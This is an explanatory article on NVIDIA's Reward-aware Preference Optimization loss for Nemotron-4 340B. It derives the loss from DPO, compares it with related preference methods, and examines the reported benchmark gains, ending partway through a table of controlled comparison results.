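# Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), the preference loss NVIDIA introduced with Nemotron-4 340B

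## Why did NVIDIA want an alternative to DPO?

Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) is a loss function for training a language model on pairs of better and worse responses to the same prompt. NVIDIA introduced it in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), which describes a family of open 340-billion-parameter language models. RPO modifies an earlier loss, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO uses only the order of the two responses, whereas RPO trains the model to match the gap between the scores that a separate reward model gave them.

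Other methods are also abbreviated RPO. *Relative Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares each good response with bad responses to the same prompt and to similar ones, and gives more weight to comparisons between closely related prompts. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses the name Regularized Preference Optimization for the DPO loss plus a term that trains the model to imitate good responses. Neither method uses the difference between two reward scores as a target.

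The confusion extends to software. An older version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a manual page for the training library TRL, describes a setting called `rpo_alpha` that combines an imitation loss with the DPO loss. The setting of the same name in Swift's *RLHF* guide also adds an imitation loss, while EasyDeL, another library, labels its `rpo_alpha` as Relative Preference Optimization. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also uses "RPO" for Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, which again combines DPO with imitation. The current *DPO Trainer* page does not list NVIDIA's version among its losses, so a reader who finds "rpo" in a configuration file should check the formula behind it.

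### Preference pairs, reward models and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, a language model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers usually correct this in two steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference training then uses comparisons between a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ to the same prompt $x$.

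The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a reward model, a separate model that gives a response a numerical quality score $r(x,y)$. Developers commonly fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in score into a probability of winning:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

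Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of winning with a lead of 1 point, and 95% with a lead of 3. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

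RLHF then trains the language model, known as the policy $\pi$, to produce responses that score highly. A reward model has errors, and a policy trained on the score alone can end up exploiting them. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{ref}$, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(y|x)\big)$$

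The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{ref})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Reinforcement learning optimizes this objective by repeatedly sampling responses from the policy, scoring them and adjusting the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, called the whole procedure complex and often unstable, and proposed DPO to avoid it.

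### How DPO does without a reward model

DPO rests on the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through the algebra line by line. In short, writing out the KL term and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

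Now define a new distribution over responses, proportional to $\pi_{ref}\cdot\exp(r/\beta)$:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The normalising term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second part does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

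Suppose, for example, that the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, the reward model scores one of them 1 point higher, and $\beta = 0.5$. The optimal policy then makes the better response $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. If the difference is only 0.1 points, the ratio is about 1.2. In both cases the weaker response keeps some probability, and how much depends on the difference in reward.

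Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. DPO never needs it. Let $h_\pi(y)$ stand for a response's log-ratio, which measures how much more or less likely the policy makes it than the reference policy does:

$$h_\pi(y) = \log\pi(y|x) - \log\pi_{ref}(y|x)$$

Solving the formula for the optimal policy for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,h_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

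so any policy defines an implicit reward, namely the one for which that policy would be optimal. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is therefore the same for both and cancels. Putting the remaining terms into the Bradley-Terry formula, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen response wins, gives the DPO loss:

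$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\pi(y_c) - h_\pi(y_r)\big]\Big)$$

The expression inside the sigmoid is the implicit gap. Training lowers the loss by widening this gap. It requires only the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to stored responses, with no separate reward model and no sampling.

### Nemotron-4 340B up to the end of its DPO stage

NVIDIA had a reward model that was strong for its time. The company built it on the Nemotron-4 base model using HelpSteer2, a human-annotated dataset. According to *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the dataset has 10,681 prompts, most of them from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, with two responses to each. At least three annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on five attributes (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity). When their helpfulness ratings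 were too far apart, two more annotators rated the response, and the team kept the three ratings that agreed best.

The reward model predicts these ratings by regression rather than with the Bradley-Terry formula. A weighted sum combines the five predictions into one score. For the 340B model, Wang and colleagues used weights of 0.3, 0.74, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33 in the order above, so verbosity counts against a response. NVIDIA reported that regression was better than pairwise ranking at separating helpfulness from length and at grading responses of similar quality. Regression also suits RPO because the ratings use a fixed scale, which gives the difference between two scores some basis in human judgement.

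In June 2024 the reward model ranked first on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a known better and worse response. Its overall accuracy was 92.0%. RewardBench accuracy measures only how often a model gives the better response the higher score, so this result is good evidence that the model ranks responses correctly but little evidence that the differences between its scores are the right size.

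Human annotation was slow and expensive, and by NVIDIA's count over 98% of its SFT and preference data was synthetic. People supplied only about 20,000 examples, half for SFT and half for HelpSteer2. The open model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct wrote synthetic prompts, which NVIDIA mixed with real ones from public collections. NVIDIA generated the data in rounds. Mixtral produced the first set of responses, and an intermediate Nemotron model trained on that set outperformed Mixtral and generated the data for the next round.

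To build preference pairs, NVIDIA collected responses to each prompt from several intermediate models. It also made a harder set by sampling repeatedly from its best-scoring model on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. Two samples from the same strong model will often be close in quality, which matters for the problem with DPO described below.

NVIDIA then had to decide which response in each pair was better. For mathematics problems with known answers, it chose a correct response and rejected an incorrect one. For instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs, it used a verifier to pick the better response. Most prompts have no such objective test. For these, in early rounds, NVIDIA asked a language model which response was better, asked again with the order swapped, and kept the pair only if the model picked the same response both times. Later it switched to the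 reward model, which scores each response separately, and chose the response with the higher score.

NVIDIA switched from the language-model judge to the reward model because the reward model was more accurate on Chat-Hard, the part of RewardBench where the two responses are hard to tell apart. The reward model averaged 87% there and the judge 54%, when guessing would give 50%. The judge's score was low even for a language-model judge of that period. In the RewardBench results that NVIDIA published, general chat models scored between 60.3% (Claude 3 Opus) and 80.6% (Gemini 1.5 Pro), all below the reward model.

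NVIDIA began training the policy with two rounds of SFT because it had found that learning every kind of task at once caused conflicts, especially in coding. The first round used about 800,000 synthetic coding examples. The second used 200,000 examples of many kinds, with 2% of the coding data mixed in to limit forgetting. NVIDIA then ran DPO for one pass over 160,000 preference pairs. The scores after each stage, all from 2024, were as follows.

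| Benchmark | After code SFT | After general SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) | 6.79 | 7.99 | 7.90 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, %) | 72.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics, %) | 77.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| HumanEval (Python coding, %) | 70.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions, strict score by prompt, %) | 46.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 |

Most of the improvement in this table came from general SFT. DPO changed each percentage score by less than one point, and its gain on HumanEval was one more problem solved out of 164. The MT-Bench score fell slightly.

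### The problems NVIDIA reported

One of several faults NVIDIA reported observing while training with DPO was that the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell steadily as the gap between them grew, even when the chosen response was good. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If the chosen response becomes ten times less likely and the rejected one a hundred times less likely, the loss still decreases.

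Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses, a, b and c. The reference policy assigns them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the only training pair prefers a to b. A policy that never produces b minimizes the DPO loss however it divides its probability between a and c. It could give half to c, the worst response, which does not appear in the training data. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, reached the same conclusion for the general case and explained why the rejected response tends to dominate. The gradient with respect to its probability contains the factor $1/\pi(y_r|x)$, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The current Hugging Face manual describes it as normal for DPO to work mainly by suppressing rejected responses.

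NVIDIA's choice of $\beta$ probably made the effect stronger. The company searched values from 0.0003 to 0.003, while Hugging Face's default is 0.1. At $\beta = 0.001$, the log-ratios of the two responses must differ by 1,000 before the implicit gap reaches 1, so the push to separate them weakens very slowly.

NVIDIA added an SFT loss on the chosen responses, with a small weight, to keep their probability up. Since imitating poor responses would do harm, it used the reward model to select pairs with high-quality chosen responses where no ground truth existed, which is how it arrived at the 160,000 pairs. Cho and colleagues later found this combination sensitive to the weight on the SFT term. The DPO part of the gradient shrinks as the implicit gap widens, but the SFT part does not. Too small a weight leaves DPO's behaviour unchanged, while too large a weight makes the SFT term dominate and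 moves the policy away from the reference.

NVIDIA also found that the policy tended to overfit when trained long enough, and that improving one benchmark usually made another worse, such as MMLU falling as MT-Bench rose. The DPO checkpoint in the table shows a mild version of the reverse, with MMLU rising and MT-Bench falling.

RPO arose most directly from a problem with rejected responses that were nearly as good as the chosen ones. NVIDIA noticed that some rejected responses in its data were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, while others were far worse. DPO widened the gap in both cases, which led to overfitting and to what NVIDIA called unnecessary "unlearning" of high-quality rejected responses.

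The cause is DPO's binary label, which records which response is better but not by how much. For example, two pairs might each have a chosen response that scores 4.0, while the rejected response scores 3.9 in one pair and 1.0 in the other. DPO treats the pairs the same because its loss doesn't include the scores. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so the implicit reward gap is zero for both pairs and both receive an equally strong push to widen it. The push doesn't stop at any finite gap, because $-\log\sigma$ keeps falling as its argument rises. Training therefore lowers the probability of the 3.9 response relative to its partner as strongly as it does for the 1.0 response, although a user would have been happy with either the 4.0 or the 3.9.

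DPO would handle the close pair correctly if the data contained many independent preference labels for it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response whose reward is 0.1 points higher is preferred about 52.5% of the time. If the labels were split in that proportion, DPO's loss would be lowest at an implicit reward gap of 0.1. But each of NVIDIA's pairs had only one label, and the reward model would always rank the pair the same way, so a near-tie entered training as a certain win. Such ties were especially likely among responses sampled repeatedly from a single strong model.

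NVIDIA already had an estimate of how much better the preferred response was in most of its pairs, because the reward model had scored both responses to rank them. DPO uses only the ranking. RPO trains the gap between the policy's implicit rewards for the two responses towards the difference in their scores.

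## How does the RPO loss work, and how is it related to DPO?

For each pair of responses, RPO compares two numbers. One is the implicit gap from DPO. The other is the reward gap multiplied by a scaling factor $\eta$:

$$a = \beta\,\big[h_\pi(y_c) - h_\pi(y_r)\big], \qquad b = \eta\,\big[r^*(x,y_c) - r^*(x,y_r)\big]$$

The loss is a distance between $a$ and $b$, $\mathcal{L}_{RPO} = \mathbb{D}[a\,\|\,b]$, which is zero when $a = b$. Training changes the policy and therefore $a$. Since $b$ depends only on the reward model $r^*$, developers can compute the rewards for a fixed dataset once and store them. According to *Model Alignment by DPO, RPO, and IPO*, the user guide to NVIDIA's training software, every example should include a chosen reward and a rejected reward.

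For Nemotron-4, NVIDIA used this distance:

$$\mathbb{D}[a\,\|\,b] = \sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)} + \big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}$$

The sigmoid turns each gap into a Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen response is preferred, $\sigma(b)$ under the reward model and $\sigma(a)$ under the policy's implicit reward. The formula is the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions with those probabilities. NVIDIA calls this the backward Bernoulli KL divergence, and RPO with this distance is called RPO-bwd.

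### The gradient

Expanding the logarithms gives

$$\mathbb{D}[a\,\|\,b] = -\sigma(b)\log\sigma(a) - \big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\sigma(-a) - H(\sigma(b))$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the reward model's coin flip. It does not depend on the policy, so it has no effect on training. The rest is the cross-entropy between the policy's prediction and a soft label, $\sigma(b)$, where DPO has a hard label of 1.

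The first term contains the DPO loss for the pair, and the second contains the same loss with the two responses swapped. RPO-bwd is therefore the average DPO loss over unlimited simulated labels, a share $\sigma(b)$ of which favour the chosen response. The reward model's scores replace the many labels that DPO would need when two responses are nearly tied.

Differentiating with respect to the implicit gap gives

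$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{RPO}}{\partial a} = \sigma(a) - \sigma(b), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{DPO}}{\partial a} = \sigma(a) - 1$$

The gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is either expression times $\beta\,[\nabla\log\pi(y_c|x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_r|x)]$. So for a given pair, both losses move the policy along the same line and differ only in the scalar factor. This factor matters a good deal, since *Direct Preference Optimization* reported that a version of DPO without it could make the model degenerate.

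DPO's multiplier is negative at every finite gap, so training always widens the gap. RPO's multiplier reaches zero at $a = b$ and is positive when $a > b$, so training then narrows the gap. The table gives the gradient for a close pair with $b = 0.5$, for a clear win with $b = 3$, and for DPO, whose gradient is the same for both pairs.

| Implicit gap $a$ | RPO-bwd, $b = 0.5$ | RPO-bwd, $b = 3$ | DPO |
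|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | −0.12 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| 1 | +0.11 | −0.22 | −0.27 |
| 3 | +0.33 | 0 | −0.05 |

At the start, RPO pushes the two responses in the close pair apart about a quarter as strongly as those in the clear win. By $a = 1$, the close pair has overshot its target, so RPO pulls its responses back together, while the clear win is still below its target.

An implicit gap of 1 can require a large change in probability. With $\beta = 0.01$, the two log-ratios must differ by 100. For example, the chosen response's log-probability could rise by 50 and the rejected one's could fall by 50. If each response is 500 tokens long, that is a change of 0.1 per token, which makes each token of the chosen response about 10% more likely on average and each token of the rejected one about 10% less likely.

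RPO constrains the relative probability of the two responses but not their absolute probabilities. In Liu and colleagues' earlier example, a, b and c start at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the only pair prefers a to b. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a target of 0.5, the RPO loss is zero whenever a is $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely as b. Probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 satisfy this, but so do 0.07, 0.03 and 0.90, which put most of the probability on c, the worst response. RPO stops pushing the two responses apart once they reach the target gap. This removes one cause of falling probabilities, but both responses can still become less likely as the policy approaches the target. This may be why NVIDIA kept a small SFT loss on the chosen responses when it trained with RPO.

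### DPO and its relatives as special cases

As $b$ grows without limit, $\sigma(b)$ approaches 1, the entropy term vanishes, and the RPO-bwd loss becomes $-\log\sigma(a)$, which is the DPO loss. DPO is therefore RPO-bwd with an infinite reward gap for every pair.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) had already traced DPO's overfitting to this infinity. If one response always wins, the Bradley-Terry formula requires an infinite difference in reward, and the optimal policy never produces the loser, whatever the value of $\beta$. With only one label per pair, every win looks certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argued that ordinary RLHF suffers less because its reward model never fits the infinite scores, and that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model. RPO restores it by using a reward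 model's scores, which are finite.

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later NVIDIA paper, treats RPO as a family of losses and classifies other methods within it by their distance and target.

| Method | Distance | Target for the implicit gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Backward KL | Infinite |
| cDPO | Backward KL | One finite value for all pairs |
| IPO | Squared | ½ for all pairs |
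| Distill DPO | Squared | The pair's reward gap |
| BRAIn, with two responses | Backward KL | The pair's reward gap, with $\beta = 1$ |
| RPO in Nemotron-4 | Backward KL | The pair's reward gap, with adjustable $\beta$ |

Conservative DPO (cDPO) allows for mistakes in the preference labels by assuming that every label has the same probability $c$ of being correct. If $c = 0.9$, the target gap is $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2. This target is finite, but it is the same for a near-tie as for a clear win. When a dataset has no rewards, NVIDIA's software fills in the same default chosen and rejected rewards for every pair. Every pair then has the same target, so the loss can become cDPO while still being called RPO.

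Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' own remedy is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). It minimizes the squared difference between the log-ratio gap and a constant, $1/(2\beta)$, so the loss also doesn't depend on how much better the chosen response is.

Distill DPO does use this information. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proposed its loss, $(a - b)^2$ with $\eta = 1$. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of both gaps and leaves the square unchanged, so the data don't need chosen and rejected labels. The same is true of RPO-bwd.

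Fisch and colleagues also proved that if the data cover every possible prompt and response, the policy that minimizes their loss maximizes the RLHF objective. The same argument applies to RPO-bwd, because both distances are zero only when $a = b$. But a real dataset has only a handful of responses per prompt, and the three-response example above shows how much of the policy a single pair leaves undetermined.

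In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) criticize DPO, as NVIDIA does, for ignoring how strong a preference is. They subtract an offset, larger for stronger preferences, from the implicit reward gap inside DPO's sigmoid. The gradient of their loss shrinks once the gap passes the offset but never changes sign, so the offset acts as a soft minimum for the gap. RPO instead sets a target for the gap, and its gradient pushes the gap back if it overshoots.

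The closest predecessor is BRAIn, which Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues published in February 2024, four months before the Nemotron-4 report. BRAIn uses Bayes' rule to combine the SFT model's prior over responses with the reward, which indicates how likely each response is to be good. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the resulting posterior over good responses is the optimal RLHF policy. BRAIn samples several responses, computes each one's share of their total probability under the posterior and under the current policy, and minimizes the KL divergence between the two sets of shares. Sun and colleagues prove that with two responses sampled from the reference policy, this objective equals RPO-bwd at $\beta = \eta = 1$.

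Pandey and colleagues had also tested the effect of the soft label alone. They trained a 7-billion-parameter dialogue model on pairs that a reward model had scored, once with DPO's hard label and once with the soft one. With the soft label, the win rate against the dataset's own responses rose from 87.4% to 89.2% with the same reward model as the judge, and from about 67% to 69% with Mixtral as the judge. The benefit was small, and the uncertainty was about one point either way.

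NVIDIA's loss was therefore not new in itself, and the Nemotron-4 report lists BRAIn, Distill DPO, IPO and cDPO as related methods. RPO added a $\beta$ that developers can set separately from the reward scale, and a general form that lets them swap one distance for another. NVIDIA also applied the loss to pairs from a mixture of models, whereas BRAIn samples from a known policy and corrects for any difference between that policy and the prior.

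### What β and η control

At the target, the difference between the two log-ratios is $\eta/\beta$ times the reward gap, so doubling $\eta$ or halving $\beta$ doubles that difference. The ratio $\eta/\beta$ determines the optimal policy, which is the one RLHF would reach with a KL penalty of $\beta/\eta$.

With squared distance, that is all $\eta$ does:

$$\big(\beta\,\Delta h - \eta\,\Delta r\big)^2 = \eta^2\Big(\tfrac{\beta}{\eta}\,\Delta h - \Delta r\Big)^2$$

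Here $\Delta h$ and $\Delta r$ are the differences in log-ratio and in reward. The factor $\eta^2$ only rescales the loss, which has much the same effect as changing the learning rate, so Sun and colleagues fixed $\eta$ at 1 for squared distance and tuned $\beta$.

With KL distance, $\eta$ also determines how much influence each pair has on training relative to the others, because the sigmoid flattens out for large gaps. The table shows the size of the gradient with respect to $a$ at the start of training for the same two pairs as before, with reward gaps of 0.1 and 3.

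| $\eta$ | Reward gap 0.1 | Reward gap 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.074 | 30 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.45 | 18 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.1 |

When all the gaps are small, RPO-bwd is close to $(a-b)^2/8$ and behaves like Distill DPO, with early gradients proportional to the reward gap. When $\eta$ is large, the loss treats the preferred response as almost certain to win in nearly every pair, and the early gradients are almost those of DPO. Scaling $\beta$ by the same factor as $\eta$ would keep the optimal policy the same in all three rows, but training would approach it differently. For Nemotron-4, NVIDIA fixed $\eta$ at 1 and searched $\beta$ from 0.001 to 1. Sun and colleagues later tuned both for offline RPO-bwd, with $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.01 and $\eta$ from 1 to 100.

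At the low end of these ranges for $\beta$, the target is very large. With $\beta = 0.001$ and $\eta = 1$, the target log-ratio difference is 100 even for a reward gap of 0.1, and 3,000 for a gap of 3. A short training run may end well before the policy reaches the target. RPO would then differ from DPO mainly in giving less weight to pairs with similar rewards, and the gradient would seldom reverse, since it does so only past the target.

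### Errors in the reward gap

When a reward model ranks the pairs, DPO depends only on the order of the scores, while RPO also depends on their scale. Doubling every score would leave the ranking and DPO's training data the same but would double every RPO target. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.5$, a lead of 1 point made the better response 7.4 times as likely as the other. After doubling, it would be 55 times as likely.

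A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula has a natural scale, since $\sigma$ of a score difference is its estimate of how often people prefer one response to the other. NVIDIA instead trained its reward model to predict ratings by regression. With $\eta = 1$, RPO treats a 1-point lead as a 73% chance of being preferred, but the reward model's training doesn't ensure that 73% is right. Tuning $\eta$ can correct the overall scale, but it doesn't help if a 1-point lead means more for one kind of prompt than for another.

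The reward model's mistakes about individual pairs do more direct damage. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the reward model scores one of them 3 points higher because its tone is more confident. With $\eta = 1$, the initial gradient is −0.45, nearly as strong as DPO's, and it doesn't reach zero until the implicit gap reaches 3. RPO then suppresses a good response, which NVIDIA designed it to avoid. DPO would do no better if the same reward model had ranked this pair, since it would push in the same direction without a stopping point.

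DPO has the advantage when the preference label is more reliable than the reward model. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the correct response is the chosen one. If the reward model scores the incorrect response 3 points higher, $b$ is −3 and the initial RPO gradient is +0.45, so RPO would train the policy towards the wrong answer. DPO's gradient would still be −0.50, towards the right answer. Developers can avoid this problem with RPO by basing the reward for such pairs on the answer check.

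Because a single poor reward model could mislead Distill DPO, Fisch and colleagues proposed using several. Their "pessimistic" version matches the policy to whichever reward model in the set it can fit most closely, and adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They tested their methods on summarization, with training sets in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time. The distilled policies did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data, especially with the pessimistic penalty. This supports matching reward gaps when the preference data are skewed, but they tested squared distance rather than RPO-bwd.

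### Several responses and online sampling

RPO extends to $K$ responses to the same prompt. Let $a_k = \beta\,h_\pi(y_k)$ and $b_k = \eta\,r^*(x,y_k)$ for each response. RPO-bwd turns each list of numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, which generalizes the sigmoid:

$$q_k^a = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}, \qquad q_k^b = \frac{e^{b_k}}{\sum_j e^{b_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_k q_k^b \log\frac{q_k^b}{q_k^a}$$

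Adding a constant to every $a_k$ leaves the softmax unchanged, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels as it does for pairs. The gradient is again a difference of probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_k} = q_k^a - q_k^b$$

Suppose four responses have scaled rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Their target shares are 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07, while the policy's shares start at 0.25 each. The gradients are −0.28, +0.05, +0.05 and +0.18, so training raises the best response relative to the other three and lowers the worst most. In Pandey and colleagues' dialogue experiment, comparing 32 responses at once instead of in 16 pairs raised one win rate from 89.2% to 93.3% and the other from 69% to 74%, larger gains than the soft label had brought.

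Squared distance needs a different way to remove $\log Z(x)$. RPO-sqloo subtracts from each value the average of the others, a step known as leave-one-out:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k\big(\hat a_k - \hat b_k\big)^2, \qquad \hat a_k = a_k - \bar a_{-k}, \qquad \hat b_k = b_k - \bar b_{-k}$$

Here $\bar a_{-k}$ and $\bar b_{-k}$ are the averages over the other $K-1$ responses. In the same example, the values of $\hat b_k$ are 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33. The two middle responses score the average of the others, so RPO-sqloo initially pushes them neither up nor down, while RPO-bwd pushes them down slightly.

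Both losses can be trained on stored responses (offline) or on newly generated ones (online). At each step of online training, the policy generates $K$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the optimizer makes one gradient update on the loss. The gradient flows through the responses' log-probabilities but not through the sampling.

Online RPO-sqloo turns out to be an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, recommended RLOO as a simpler replacement for PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF. It subtracts the KL penalty from each response's reward, giving $R_k = r(x,y_k) - \beta\,h_\pi(y_k)$, and moves the policy in the direction

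$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\Big[R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}R_j\Big]\nabla\log\pi(y_k|x)$$

A response that scores above the average of the others becomes more likely, and one below that average becomes less likely. With $\eta = 1$, $a_k - b_k$ equals $-R_k$, so the gradient of the RPO-sqloo loss is the negative of the RLOO direction, times a constant that the learning rate can absorb. Since RPO minimizes a loss and RLOO maximizes a reward, the two make the same update. This equivalence requires responses sampled from the current policy. On stored responses, the same formula is ordinary regression.

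Online RPO-bwd replaces the bracket in the RLOO formula with $q_k^b - q_k^a$, which always lies between −1 and 1, so an extreme reward can't make the update very large, as it can in RLOO. Sun and colleagues compare this to GRPO, which also scores a group of responses against one another and divides by the spread of their rewards. But when the rewards are nearly equal, GRPO magnifies the small differences between them, while the softmax keeps them small.

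PPO itself falls outside the RPO family. It can assign credit to individual tokens, while RPO gives each complete response a single score.

Generating responses during training is slow, so developers can work in rounds, sampling a new batch from the latest policy and making that policy the new reference, which resets the implicit gap to zero. If a pair with the same reward gap recurred in three rounds and reached its target each time, its log-ratio difference from the original reference would be three times as large as after one round. Dividing $\beta$ by three would set the same final target in a single round, but Sun and colleagues consider rounds less prone to reward hacking because developers can check each new reference policy's quality before continuing.

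## How much did RPO improve Nemotron-4, and does it beat DPO?

RPO was the last stage of Nemotron-4's training, after SFT and DPO. NVIDIA started the first round from the DPO checkpoint and used the same checkpoint as the reference policy. The training set had 300,000 preference pairs, nearly twice as many as the DPO stage, with a looser quality filter on the chosen responses. NVIDIA fixed the learning rate at $3\times10^{-7}$ and $\eta$ at 1, and tuned $\beta$. The SFT loss on the chosen responses had a weight of only $10^{-5}$, the lowest value in the range NVIDIA had searched for DPO. With so little weight on imitating the chosen responses, mediocre ones do less harm, which may be why NVIDIA could relax the filter.

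NVIDIA then ran two more rounds, each starting from the previous round's checkpoint and using it as the reference policy. It released the third round's model as Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct.

| Benchmark | After DPO | RPO round 1 | RPO round 2 | RPO round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| IFEval (prompts with every checkable instruction followed, %) | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
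| GSM8K (school mathematics, %) | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (Python coding, %) | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, %) | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |

The largest gain by far was 18.2 points on IFEval, 16.5 of which came in the first round. The model matched Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct on IFEval after DPO and was ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview (77.1%) after RPO. On HumanEval, it solved ten more of the 164 problems after the three rounds, but was still well behind Llama-3-70B-Instruct (81.7%) and Qwen-2-72B-Instruct (86.0%). Its MMLU score hardly changed.

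NVIDIA wrote that RPO raised all the metrics uniformly. That is true of the first round and of the three rounds combined, but HumanEval fell by four problems in the second round and MT-Bench fell by 0.09 in the third. Changes this small may be noise. NVIDIA had complained that DPO improved one benchmark at the expense of another, and these results show little sign of that with RPO.

### Why these scores cannot settle the question

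Several things besides the loss changed between the DPO stage and the RPO stage. The dataset nearly doubled, the filter was looser, the SFT term was weaker and the reference policy was a better model. The RPO checkpoints also had more training in total. NVIDIA did not report results for training the DPO checkpoint with three more rounds of DPO on the same 300,000 pairs, the comparison that would isolate the effect of the loss.

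The data could explain much of the jump on IFEval in particular. NVIDIA built some of its prompts by adding checkable instructions from the templates IFEval uses. Pairs built on these prompts train almost exactly the skill that IFEval measures. If they made up a larger share of the RPO dataset than of the DPO dataset, the score could have risen sharply with either loss.

### A controlled comparison

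In January 2025 Sun and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, published experiments that let them change one element at a time. They thought ordinary benchmarks were too noisy and too loosely connected to the training data for this purpose. In a trial run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the MT-Bench score fluctuated so much during training that it was almost uninformative. This is another reason to give little weight to the later MT-Bench changes in Nemotron-4.

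The experiments used the Nemotron-4 reward model in place of human judgement, both to score the training responses and to evaluate the finished models. Because its scores were defined as the truth, the experiments measure how well each method optimizes a known target, but not whether people would have liked the results.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B, each on 100,000 responses from Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. For preference training, they took 120,000 other prompts from real chatbot conversations and sampled several responses to each from the fine-tuned model. They used the response with the highest reward as the chosen one and a random response as the rejected one. They picked settings and checkpoints using 1,024 validation prompts, then tested on 1,024 more prompts from the same source and 805 from AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. The win rates below are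 against the fine-tuned model before preference training, so 50% means no improvement.

| Method | 8B, test prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, test prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| RPO-bwd, offline, 2 responses | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| RPO-bwd, offline, 4 responses | 70.2% | 72.3% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
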